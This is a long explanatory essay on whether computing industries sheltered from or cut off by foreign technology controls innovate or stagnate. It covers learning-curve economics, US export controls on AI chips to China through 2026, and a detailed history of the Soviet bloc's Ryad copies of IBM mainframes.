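# Do protected computing industries innovate or stagnate when cut off from foreign technology?

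## What protection and isolation mean, and how to measure falling behind

A protected computing industry makes computers or chips for a home market that its government keeps largely closed to foreign products through bans, tariffs or purchasing rules. Governments usually do this hoping for indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with machines that local firms design and make. A foreign government can also isolate an industry through export controls, which forbid its own firms, and sometimes firms elsewhere, to sell certain goods or know-how abroad. The Soviet Union and its allies built computers under a Western embargo for about forty years. Brazil closed its market for small computers in the late 1970s and reopened it in 1992. China now makes AI chips under American export controls and has added import barriers of its own.

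The question of whether protected computing industries innovate or stagnate rarely has a clear answer, partly because those industries lost access to very different things. Technology isolation can mean going without foreign products, components, know-how or research, and a country may choose it or have it imposed. A firm whose customers cannot buy foreign computers, but which can itself buy any foreign chip, is in a comfortable position, while a firm that cannot buy chipmaking machines is in a harder one.

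People who call an industry innovative are usually comparing its products with its own earlier ones, while people who call it stagnant are usually comparing them with the frontier, the best product or process available anywhere in the world at the time. Both can be right about the same industry. If its machines double in speed every two years while frontier machines double every eighteen months, its engineers are making real progress, but its customers' machines fall further behind the frontier every year.

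### Four things that isolation can block

Finished machines are the easiest thing to block because customs officers can count them at the border. Blocking them hurts users, such as banks, universities and AI laboratories, but helps local manufacturers, whose customers can no longer import foreign machines. Manufacturers gain whether their own government or a foreign one blocks the machines, so an embargo on finished machines alone shelters them much as a tariff would. However, users can still rent foreign machines abroad. A Chinese company, for example, can run its software on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything.

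Losing access to foreign components and manufacturing tools, by contrast, hurts the manufacturers that depend on them. A computer maker needs processors and memory, and a chipmaker needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. A government that wants to nurture a computer industry therefore has reason to keep foreign computers out but let foreign chips in, while one that wants to hold back a rival's industry has reason to restrict its access to manufacturing tools.

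Besides parts, engineers need know-how, meaning the process recipes, the design methods and the habits that turn a factory with mostly defective output into one with mostly good output. Firms pass it on when they license designs, train a customer's staff or service equipment they have sold. A government can forbid all of these, but it has much less control over reverse engineering, in which engineers take a product apart to recover its design. American officials knew this during the Cold War. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the feasibility of reverse engineering among the points reviewers weighed for each controlled item.

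Published research is the hardest to block, and Western governments have mostly not tried. Soviet programmers read Western work from early on (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). Chinese scientists today also produce much research of their own, and China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

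| | Soviet bloc, 1950 to 1991 | Brazil, late 1970s to 1992 | China, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished machines | Western embargo on listed computers, with exceptions | Brazil's own ban on foreign small computers; mainframes still came in | US limits on the best AI chips; Beijing's own import licences |
| Components and tools | Western embargo on listed electronics and machinery | Largely open, under government import permits | US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools; US controls on advanced memory |
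| Know-how | Western controls on technical data; Soviet limits on foreign contacts | Brazil's own limits on licensing foreign designs | US controls on technology, servicing and the work of American staff |
| Published research | Open in the West; Soviet secrecy and travel rules got in the way | Open | Mostly open |
| Main source of the blocking | Western governments | Brazil's own government | The United States, then Beijing as well |

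The last row affects how much each case can prove. Brazil's government chose what to exclude and could change its mind, so its record is fairly direct evidence about protection. The Soviet record is harder to interpret. Goodman stresses how difficult it was to transplant computing into an economic system so unlike the one in which it grew up, and this would have been difficult even without an embargo. Western and Soviet policies also influenced each other. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet policy.

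China's computing industry is both restricted by foreign export controls and protected by its own government. In January 2026 Washington agreed to license sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip one generation behind the company's best. By August Beijing was letting it in only under its own case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks finding customers for Chinese chipmakers matters more to Beijing than getting Nvidia's superior chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American controls therefore explain only part of why Chinese buyers turn to Huawei.

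None of these barriers was complete, either, and the degree of isolation could change within a single case. Under the Cold War embargo, a Western firm could ask for a one-time exception to sell a listed item, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which had the reputation of wanting the strictest embargo, filed about half of the requests, because American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of so many computers. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, describes how Washington let the British sell slower computers to the East to keep them in the embargo, while it strictly controlled sales of faster ones. Goodman judged the Soviet computer industry less isolated in the 1970s than in the 1960s because of a massive transfer of foreign technology.

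### Lag and ratio gap

There are two common ways to measure how far behind an industry is. The lag is the number of years the follower takes to reach a given level after the leader does. The ratio gap is the leader's performance or output divided by the follower's at the same time.

One short formula connects them. Suppose the frontier multiplies by *g* every year, and the follower is *L* years behind. Then the follower has today what the frontier had *L* years ago, and since that time the frontier has multiplied by *g* a total of *L* times. So:

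ratio gap = *g*^*L*

If the frontier improves by 30% a year (*g* = 1.3), a four-year lag is a ratio gap of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9 to 1. If the frontier multiplies by 3.3 a year, the same lag is a ratio gap of about 119 to 1. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown at that faster rate since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed).

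Rearranging the formula gives the lag, which is the logarithm of the ratio gap divided by the logarithm of *g*. A ratio gap of 25 to 1 is a lag of about twelve years at *g* = 1.3, but only 2.7 years at *g* = 3.3. (The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is a ratio gap of more than 25.) The same industry can therefore be both "under three years behind" and "making a twenty-fifth as much."

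An industry can fall behind every year without stagnating. For example, a follower might start level with the frontier and double its output every year, while the frontier's output grows 3.3-fold annually. After five years the follower makes 32 times as much as it did at the start, and the frontier makes 391 times as much. The ratio gap has grown from 1 to about 12, and the lag from zero to about two years.

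The lag and the ratio gap can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a follower cuts its lag from six years to three while the frontier speeds up from *g* = 1.3 to *g* = 3.3. Once the faster pace has lasted three years, the ratio gap has risen from about 4.8 to about 36. Although the follower has halved its lag, a buyer comparing this year's machines would find its products much further behind the frontier than before.

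The value of *g* depends on what is being counted. The speed of the best chip, the number of chips sold and the total stock of computing power all grow at different rates, so a growth rate for one is a poor guide to a lag in another. *g* also changes over time, in which case the ratio gap is the product of the frontier's actual yearly growth factors over the last *L* years. A lag measures past progress, so a follower four years behind will reach today's frontier in four years only if it can repeat the frontier's past pace, which an industry without the same tools may not manage.

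The choice of milestone matters as much. Goodman dates the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits in a computer to late 1965, in a machine by the American firm RCA. The first Soviet computer with integrated circuits, the small Nairi-3, came in 1968 or 1969, three or four years later. But Soviet industry did not use them with real success in a medium-sized machine until 1972 or 1973, and by that standard the lag was about seven years. A lag measured by products that customers can buy in quantity is longer than one measured by announcements or prototypes, and usually more useful.

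### The controls, in order

The Western powers' joint embargo began with the Cold War. The United States restricted China's access to computing technology in several waves, and the later ones targeted AI.

- 1949 to 1994: The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950. It had no treaty behind it and no power of enforcement; members agreed unanimously on lists of goods to withhold from Communist countries. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 170 by August 1954. China faced tighter limits than the Soviet Union until 1957. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994.
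- June 2007: The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules, began to require licences for certain goods when the seller knows that they are for a "military end-use" in China. The text is in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). At the same time, as the bureau explained in *Commerce Department Announces Updated Export Controls for China* (2007), it dropped individual licences for some trusted Chinese customers.
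- May 2019: The bureau put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which firms may sell controlled goods only under licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools.
- October 2022: The bureau restricted sales to China of AI chips above set speeds, and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories to make such chips without a licence. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links between chips.
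- October 2023: The bureau rewrote the thresholds so that they caught those versions as well. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.
- December 2024: The controls reached high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The bureau also restricted more kinds of chipmaking tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
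- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The bureau put this into force on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such licences; now it would judge each application. Sales to China of a given chip could not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the shipments.
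- November 2026: The bureau turned to rented computing power. Since 19 November, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that serves Chinese companies above a set amount of computing. The threshold equals the combined speed of roughly 760 H200s, which is small for an AI data centre.

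Far fewer chips have reached China under the H200 policy than its terms would allow. Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to congressional records that Inquisitr describes in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But in July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. In mid-November, however, the company said that it had stopped shipping them, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

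Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bills would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, require tracking of advanced chips that leave the United States, and tighten limits on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 5 December 2026 the bills were not yet law and the January rule still stood, so Washington would consider an application to sell H200s. Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

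## What economic theory predicts

Economists' predictions about whether a protected or isolated industry will innovate or stagnate depend largely on how they think firms learn. For chipmaking, the learning curve is the place to start.

### The learning curve

A chip factory throws away most of its early output. As much as 90% of a new memory chip's production can be defective at first, and the share can fall below 10% as engineers tune the process. The factory pays for the bad chips too, so the cost of each working chip falls as total output builds up. Economists call this learning by doing, and they usually write it as:

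unit cost = *c* × *E*^(−*b*)

Here *E* is experience, which in the simplest version is the total number of units the firm has made so far. The constant *c* is the unit cost when *E* is 1, and *b* sets the speed of learning. Each time *E* doubles, unit cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and the cost of a chip falls from $100 to $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

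The 20% figure comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, who studied 32 firms and seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. They also asked how much a firm learns from what other firms make. Their measure of experience was roughly:

*E* = own output + *s* × everyone else's output

A firm learns a fraction *s* as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. Estimates of *s* averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned about three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's, and the rival's nationality made no real difference. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most of a firm's learning came from others' production.

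Firms did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition among a few large firms. Their average learning rate barely changes when they allow costs to fall with time as well as with output, but the rate for one chip generation drops from 18% to about 1%. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found a similar average of about 22% in data from 2004 to 2019, with strong spillovers across borders.

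### Two producers, one with a tenth of the market

Suppose one producer sells 100 million chips a year worldwide and another sells 10 million a year in a closed home market. Each producer's unit cost is $1,000 after its first million chips and falls 20% with each doubling of its own cumulative output.

If they start together, the large producer's unit cost is $227 after one year and the small producer's is $477. After five years the costs are $135 and $284. Both producers have cut their costs by 40% in four years, so the small producer's chips still cost 2.1 times as much to make, and they always will while sales stay in the same proportion. But the small producer's lag in time keeps growing. The large producer reached $284 within six months, so after five years the small producer is four and a half years behind.

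Spillovers change these numbers a great deal, especially for a latecomer. The table gives the small producer's unit cost as a multiple of the large producer's, first with no spillovers and then with *s* = 0.3, which is close to Irwin and Klenow's estimate.

| | Learns only from its own output | Also learns from the other producer |
|---|---|---|
| Both start together | 2.10 | 1.36 |
| Small producer starts three years late: after its first year | 3.28 | 1.44 |
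| Small producer starts three years late: after its fifth year | 2.44 | 1.39 |

Starting late is expensive for a producer that has to learn everything itself. It matters little when learning spills over between producers, because the latecomer gains part of the leader's experience before making any chips. Goldberg (2025), in *Industrial Policy in Chips*, compares Taiwanese and Chinese prices for one older type of silicon wafer and concludes that latecomers can enter the market at a low price where learning crosses borders.

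An effective control on know-how would move an industry from the right-hand column towards the left. It is hard to say how far, because Irwin and Klenow measured spillovers among firms that were mostly free to deal with one another, and could not tell whether knowledge spread through joint ventures, hiring or conversations between engineers. Goldberg and colleagues think much of this spread depends on deliberate choices, such as licensing a design or working closely with a customer. If so, firms and governments can withhold the knowledge.

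The example also leaves out the cost of the factory, which is on the order of $20 billion for a new chip plant (Bown and Wang 2024). That comes to $200 a chip if the plant makes 100 million chips and $2,000 a chip if it makes 10 million. A small producer can build a smaller plant, but it can't reduce the research needed for a new manufacturing process in the same way.

There is some reason to doubt that chipmakers learn by producing more. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, raised the possibility that chipmakers improve with time rather than with volume, though they noted that industry opinion was against it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* treats the learning curve as the result of deliberate engineering work to raise yields rather than a by-product of volume. In either case, a small market would be less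 of a handicap than the table suggests, since a government can pay for engineers and test runs even when there are few customers.

### Why a sheltered industry might innovate

The infant-industry argument follows from the learning curve. A new industry might become competitive after some years of production, but it never gets those years if experienced foreign firms undercut it from the start. Temporary protection gives it the sales it needs to learn, and the government can then reopen the market. Blueprints are a poor substitute for production experience, because much of the know-how is tacit, acquired only by doing the work.

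The standard objection to protecting a young industry is that a firm with good prospects could borrow to cover its early losses. The case for protection therefore needs a reason why private investors would put in too little money, such as poor access to credit, or learning that benefits other local firms that did not pay for it. Irwin and Klenow's results weaken the local learning argument, because if a firm's experience helps foreign rivals as much as domestic ones, a government has no clear reason to favour its own firms.

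Réka Juhász, an economist who has studied French cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade, thinks the infant-industry argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier. She told Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that industrial policy coincided with rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America. She also warned against applying her French results today because multinational firms can easily move technology and people around the world. That warning applies less to a country under export controls, whose firms may have no easier way to learn.

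Protection might even help an industry to export. Krugman (1986), in *Industrial Organization and International Trade*, summarised his 1984 model of two firms from different countries that sell in both. Each firm's cost of making an extra unit falls as it makes more. If one government restricts imports, its own firm sells more at home and its costs fall, while the foreign firm sells less and its costs rise. The home firm can then win customers in the foreign market, which is still open. The result is the same if costs fall through research or learning by doing. Krugman's numerical example showed that the policy could benefit the country that adopted it, provided nobody retaliated.

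The model depends on costs falling as output rises. Leahy (1993) showed that if each extra unit costs more than the last, higher home sales reduce exports. A tariff can still raise exports by encouraging firms to invest in research or capacity, and this is more likely in the long run.

Baldwin and Krugman tested the idea on the memory chip with which Japan first became a large exporter, using figures for 1978 to 1983. American firms supplied about 72% of the market outside the United States and Japan, but only 13% of the Japanese market. They treated the difference as a hidden Japanese tariff of about 26%. When they removed the tariff in their simulation, no Japanese firm entered the industry. Japan would still have been better off without it, because the barrier cost Japanese chip buyers more than it gained for Japanese producers. In a simulated trade war in which both countries closed their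 markets, prices rose in both, and rose more in Japan, which had the smaller market. These results are only suggestive, because the model fits the data only if firms competed much less fiercely than seems plausible.

Scarcity can also change what people invent, which economists call directed technical change. Acemoglu (2002) described two forces behind it. A scarce input is expensive, so it is more profitable to invent ways of getting more out of it. An abundant input has more users, so inventions that work with it have more buyers. If users cannot easily replace the scarce input, its price rises so much that inventors concentrate on getting more out of it. If users can replace it, they switch to the abundant input, and inventors concentrate on that instead. In both cases, the economy comes to depend less on the scarce input.

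A good test came in 2010, when China itself limited its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and catalysts, and their prices abroad rose 10 to 45 times. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. The foreign industries that relied most on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries. In the economists' model, these industries shrink at first, while technology is fixed, and expand relative to others once inventors have had time to respond.

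The comparison with chips is imperfect. Toyota, one of the firms that began looking for alternatives, could still buy everything else it needed. A chipmaker without advanced lithography machines may have to recreate one of the most complicated tools in the world, along with many of its parts. The incentive to invent is just as strong, but the task is much larger, and engineers may spend years reproducing a foreign tool instead of developing something new.

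### Why it might stagnate

A firm that no foreign rival can undercut has less reason to improve, and a ban shelters it more than a tariff does. Krugman's survey explains why with Jagdish Bhagwati's model of a country with a single manufacturer. Behind a tariff, the manufacturer can charge no more than the import price plus the tariff, because its customers would otherwise switch to imports. Behind a quota that fixes the quantity of imports, that limit disappears, so the manufacturer charges more and produces less. The same is true of a complete ban, which is a quota of zero. Where firms learn by producing, lower output also slows their learning.

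More domestic firms would bring more competition, but they would also split the market. Krugman describes evidence that high profits behind trade barriers attract too many firms, each working on too small a scale. How much this raises costs depends on whether know-how spreads. In the earlier example, if ten firms share the closed market and each learns only from its own output, their unit cost is 4.4 times the world producer's, compared with 2.1 times for a single firm. If firms also learn from one another and from abroad at *s* = 0.3, the ratios are 1.43 with ten firms and 1.36 with one. Competition then adds little to unit cost and is probably worth having.

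Protecting one industry also raises costs for the industries that buy from it, as when computer makers have to use more expensive local chips. Breinlich, Leromain and colleagues (2026), in *Import Liberalization as Export Destruction*, measured both this effect and Krugman's after the United States made normal trade relations with China permanent in 2000. They compared an industry more exposed to Chinese competition than three-quarters of industries with one more exposed than only a quarter. By 2007 the change had reduced exports by 13% more in the more exposed industry, as Krugman's model would predict. The same comparison for cheaper inputs showed a 20% gain in exports. In their summary for VoxEU, they conclude that raising barriers in a single sector can increase that sector's exports, but that the argument does not extend to barriers across the whole economy. A government that protects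 chips, computers and software all at once is closer to the economy-wide case.

Isolation can also cut an industry off from foreign ideas. In the trade model in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2026), American export controls sharply reduce the flow of knowledge into China and also reduce research spending in the United States. Goldberg and colleagues reviewed the history of chipmaking and found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think limited access to foreign technology is why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of South Korea and Taiwan, which had better access as American allies.

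### Five conditions to check

These arguments do not add up to a single prediction, but they do suggest what to look for in each country's record.

1. Access to foreign components. An industry that can still import parts, tools and designs should advance faster than one that cannot, even if both have a closed market for finished machines. Where access changed over time, progress should have slowed or sped up with it.

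2. Size of the market. What counts is a firm's total sales, at home and abroad, compared with those of the frontier firms. With a 20% learning rate and no spillovers, a producer with a tenth of the leader's sales has costs 110% higher, while one with half has costs only 25% higher. Large countries should therefore do better behind barriers than small ones.

3. Rivalry among domestic firms. Several competing firms should do better than one sheltered monopoly, as long as engineers, suppliers and customers carry know-how between them. Where each firm works in secret, a crowded industry may do worse than a single large firm.

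4. A credible end date or an export test. Firms that expect protection to last have less reason to hurry. Governments find it hard to make a deadline believable, and Krugman describes a similar problem with subsidies: once a firm has built its factory, the government's best choice may be to keep paying, and the firm knows this in advance. A government can instead tie its help to exports, since foreign customers are free to buy elsewhere. Export volumes alone can mislead, though. *Export-promoting Protection* (1988) shows that a protected monopolist may charge high prices at home and lower ones abroad, and so become an exporter without any fall in its costs. A better test is whether its home prices match those on the world market.

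5. Speed of the frontier. The same lag makes for a larger ratio gap when the frontier moves faster, and a follower also has less time to recover the cost of a factory. Irwin and Klenow found that memory chips had product cycles of three to five years, and that experience with one generation helped much with the next in only two of seven cases. New generations therefore gave newcomers a fresh start, and seven firms entered with one generation of chip as five others left. In another type of memory chip, however, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience carried over widely from one generation to the next. In an industry like that, a follower begins each new generation already behind.

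## The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM mainframes

Soviet engineers designed their own computers for almost twenty years before their government decided to copy IBM's. Wolcott's dissertation *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), which draws on about a hundred interviews, traces these designs back to Sergei Lebedev, whose MESM ran its first programs near Kiev in 1950 and went into regular use in 1951. Lebedev then moved to Moscow, where he led the ITMVT institute and built a series of faster machines. The best of them, the BESM-6, passed its state tests in 1967. It could carry out about a million operations a second, and Wolcott estimates that the only faster computer, the American CDC 6600, ran about three times as fast. A Moscow factory made more than 350 BESM-6s by about 1980, and Soviet scientists relied on them for two decades.

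Factories and offices had much poorer machines. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common computer for data processing, performed about 25,000 operations a second and ran for about 20 hours between failures, while American machines could run for several hundred, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). The Soviet Union made about 1,300 digital computers in 1972, against more than 20,000 in the United States. The value of Soviet computer output had grown by about 32% a year since 1960, so the industry was hardly stagnant. But its designs were mostly incompatible with one another, and buyers had to write much of their own software. They could seldom share it, even with owners of the same model, because individual machines often differed.

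### Choosing a machine to copy

In 1966 Soviet planners called for a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. IBM had recently begun selling such a family, the System/360. The Soviet family, named Ryad ("row"), was to range from 10,000 to a million operations a second. The planners put Lebedev's institute in charge, but its scientists were sceptical and did little. In February 1967 officials turned to the design bureau of the engineer V. K. Levin and gave him six months to produce a draft. Levin tells the story in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*.

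Bashir Rameev's institute in Penza designed the Ural series, the closest thing to a compatible family of Soviet computers, but his staff were already busy getting it into production. Moscow officials and scientists objected when engineers in Minsk wanted to develop their own line of small and medium machines, because they wanted the same family to include large computers. The Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev proposed a computer called Ukraine, but Moscow experts doubted that Kiev had enough production experience.

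Moscow had foreign alternatives to IBM as well. Some officials preferred to work with French companies, since President de Gaulle was then steering France away from the United States, but the French never produced a workable proposal. The British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens both sold computers with much the same structure as the System/360 and would have licensed them more cheaply than IBM, but Moscow did not find the foreign currency in time.

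A government commission decided in January 1967 that the new machines should reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that foreign programs would run on them. The final choice of IBM came only at the end of 1969. Levin says IBM was chosen because it had the most complete documentation. It published manuals for customers all over the world, and many ordinary Soviet bookshops stocked translations of some of them. Nobody in the Soviet Union had made a serious attempt to write a comparable operating system, and copying IBM's provided one immediately. In 1973 the CIA thought the Soviet Union wanted a proven design to avoid costly development and to be able to fill gaps by importing IBM machines and compatible equipment. Some Soviet specialists opposed the decision because they found copying degrading.

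Lebedev objected for a different reason. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Lebedev saw no advantage in making large and small computers compatible, because he thought they would solve such different problems that nobody would need to move a program from one to the other. He was wrong about offices and factories, which often outgrew their computers and could not afford to rewrite all their programs. His argument was stronger for scientific machines, which his institute continued to design.

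Historians still argue about the choice between IBM and ICL. Boris Malinovsky's 1994 history, which relies on Rameev's recollections, describes sharp conflicts over it. Levin answers in his essay for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum that the quarrel involved few people and had little effect because the two designs were so alike. Levin is defending his own work, since he became deputy to the series' chief designer, but he seems to be right about the machines themselves. However, a licence would also have brought help from engineers who had built and repaired the British computers, which manuals bought in a bookshop could not replace.

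Moscow then needed help from its allies. In late 1968 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to take part, reluctantly, according to the CIA. They had their own computer programmes, and all but East Germany held licences to build Western designs that could not run Ryad software. The six countries divided up the models. Hungary took the smallest and East Germany a fairly large one, while the Soviet Union kept the two largest. The computers' official name became the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials.

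### What copying involved

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that the engineers copied the System/360's architecture, meaning the features that a program depends on, such as the list of instructions and the format of data. They had to redesign most of the rest because Soviet factories could not make IBM's components.

Most models in IBM's series carried out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, stored in fast memory as a microprogram. Soviet engineers could learn from manuals what each instruction had to do, but IBM had written its microprograms for its own circuits, and they were practically useless on circuits that ran at other speeds. The CIA suspected that the designers of an early Soviet bloc model, the ES-1020, tried to use them anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed. The engineers then wrote their own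 microprograms, with mixed results. Hungarian programmers could not get an IBM program to run on an ES-1020, while East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system. The ES-1040's designers also combined several time-saving features that IBM had never put together in one model.

The circuits were harder to reproduce. Soviet factories copied the design of the 7400 series, a popular family of chips from the American firm Texas Instruments, so closely that the early circuit diagrams were identical, but they had trouble making the chips. One transistor in each circuit tended to switch off too slowly. American manufacturers fixed this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, while Soviet manufacturers added an extra transistor. From this and other details, the CIA inferred that Soviet manufacturing methods were about five to seven years behind American ones.

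The fastest of the first models, the ES-1050, used a quicker type of circuit that ran extremely hot. Its circuit boards had 12 layers, while American designers rarely used more than four layers for a similar number of such parts. Western journals had praised boards with many layers, and Soviet designers may not have realised that American engineers had lost enthusiasm after producing too many defective ones. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

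The bloc also had too few chips. The CIA estimated that building 3,000 of the smaller Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The Soviet Union made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and military producers wanted them too. Those computers would have needed about 10,000 magnetic disk units, and Soviet output of those was negligible.

The Soviet bloc copied IBM's mainframes in order to use their software. IBM's main operating systems depended on disks, so a copy without good disks could not make full use of that software. Bulgaria did much of the work on disks. It was making small numbers of a 200-megabyte drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own, and the Soviet drive came about ten years after IBM's.

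Western experts told the CIA that the Soviet bloc had taken about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though IBM supplied much of its software openly. The Soviet Union could also join the user group that exchanged IBM programs, because it owned legally imported IBM machines. In 1970 the project sent programmers to East Germany, which had one suitable IBM computer, and in 1971 its Moscow institute started up a second-hand System/360, according to Levin. But differences in hardware caused many small faults. Testing and assembling large programs is hard to learn from documents, and young programmers found the work tedious. Many of the commands stayed in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary.

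IBM's customers got spare parts, trained engineers and software fixes, while Soviet customers often got poor installation and late repairs. Several ES-1020 and ES-1022 sites reported fires, possibly because of the material in the circuit boards.

Copying was slow and expensive. Series production was meant to start in 1970, but by August 1973 the Soviet Union had built only several dozen Ryads, and the CIA judged the programme at least three years late. The Minsk factory that was supposed to make them had orders instead to triple its output of the old Minsk-32 by 1975. A medium-sized Ryad cost about 900,000 roubles, nearly three times the price of a Minsk-32. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, a senior Soviet academician, had estimated the cost of developing the series at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, against about $5 billion for IBM's original. The official rate overvalued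 the rouble, which inflates the dollar figure, but it is far from clear that copying saved any money.

### How far behind the bloc was

The most detailed measurements come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010. Its analysts mostly compared the dates when American and Soviet customers first received equivalent civilian products. They knew these dates made Soviet industry look better than it was, so they also noted what the dates left out.

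| Technology | Soviet lag in years | What the dates leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 | Quality and production capacity add at least several years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 | Output was probably 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the non-communist world's |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 | Quality and quantity add several years |
| Ryad mainframes | 7 to 8 | Quantity, quality and cost for ordinary users add about 4 years |
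| Large software systems | 5 to 10 | Possibly too few programmers had security clearance |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 | Slow disks held back computers above about 5 million operations a second |

The Soviet Union lagged only modestly in microprocessor technology, but it produced far fewer chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. If Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, it was roughly 60,000 to 600,000. The CIA acknowledged that its information on volumes was fragmentary, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap. It also noted that American manufacturers credited much of their high yields to their huge volumes, an advantage Soviet chipmakers lacked.

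The mainframes improved. The first generation's ES-1050 was meant to reach 500,000 operations a second, and the ES-1065, which the CIA thought first reached a customer in 1982, had a claimed speed of about 3 million. But the second generation arrived seven to eight years after its IBM equivalent, just as the first had. The CIA concluded that Soviet progress "has been overwhelmed by the rapid advances made in the West and Japan", and it expected the American lead to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s.

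Copying guarantees a minimum lag, because engineers cannot copy a machine until someone else has built it. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years just to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, and a factory then had to learn to make it. In 1980, the CIA expected that the bloc would have to rely more on espionage to stay compatible with IBM, because IBM was moving parts of its operating systems from published software into proprietary microprograms.

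These estimates come from an adversary, whose analysts had never tested a second-generation Ryad. They relied heavily on Soviet catalogues and brochures, which they thought too optimistic, so their estimates may understate the lag. Soviet participants do not describe a much better record. Levin, who thinks the copying was justified, concedes that the machines were not reliable enough. He adds that Ryads could not serve a significant number of people at video terminals until 1985 to 1987, when personal computers were already making such mainframes look outdated.

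### Did copying kill a better Soviet line?

Critics often complain that Ryad destroyed a promising native industry. Soviet engineers kept designing some of their own computers throughout, under the same embargo and ministries, so the clones can be compared with those machines.

The complaint has some basis. The BESM-6's chief engineer, Vladimir Melnikov, planned a successor called the BESM-10. Wolcott found that the radio industry ministry could not support both the BESM-10 and a rival design from the same institute, the El'brus, because it was converting large factories in Minsk, Penza and Kazan to make Ryads. The El'brus won, but it was also a Soviet design. Its champion, Vsevolod Burtsev, had better connections in the ministry and the commission that ran military industry. The BESM-6 stayed in production until about 1980, and between 60 and 100 units of a compatible successor followed.

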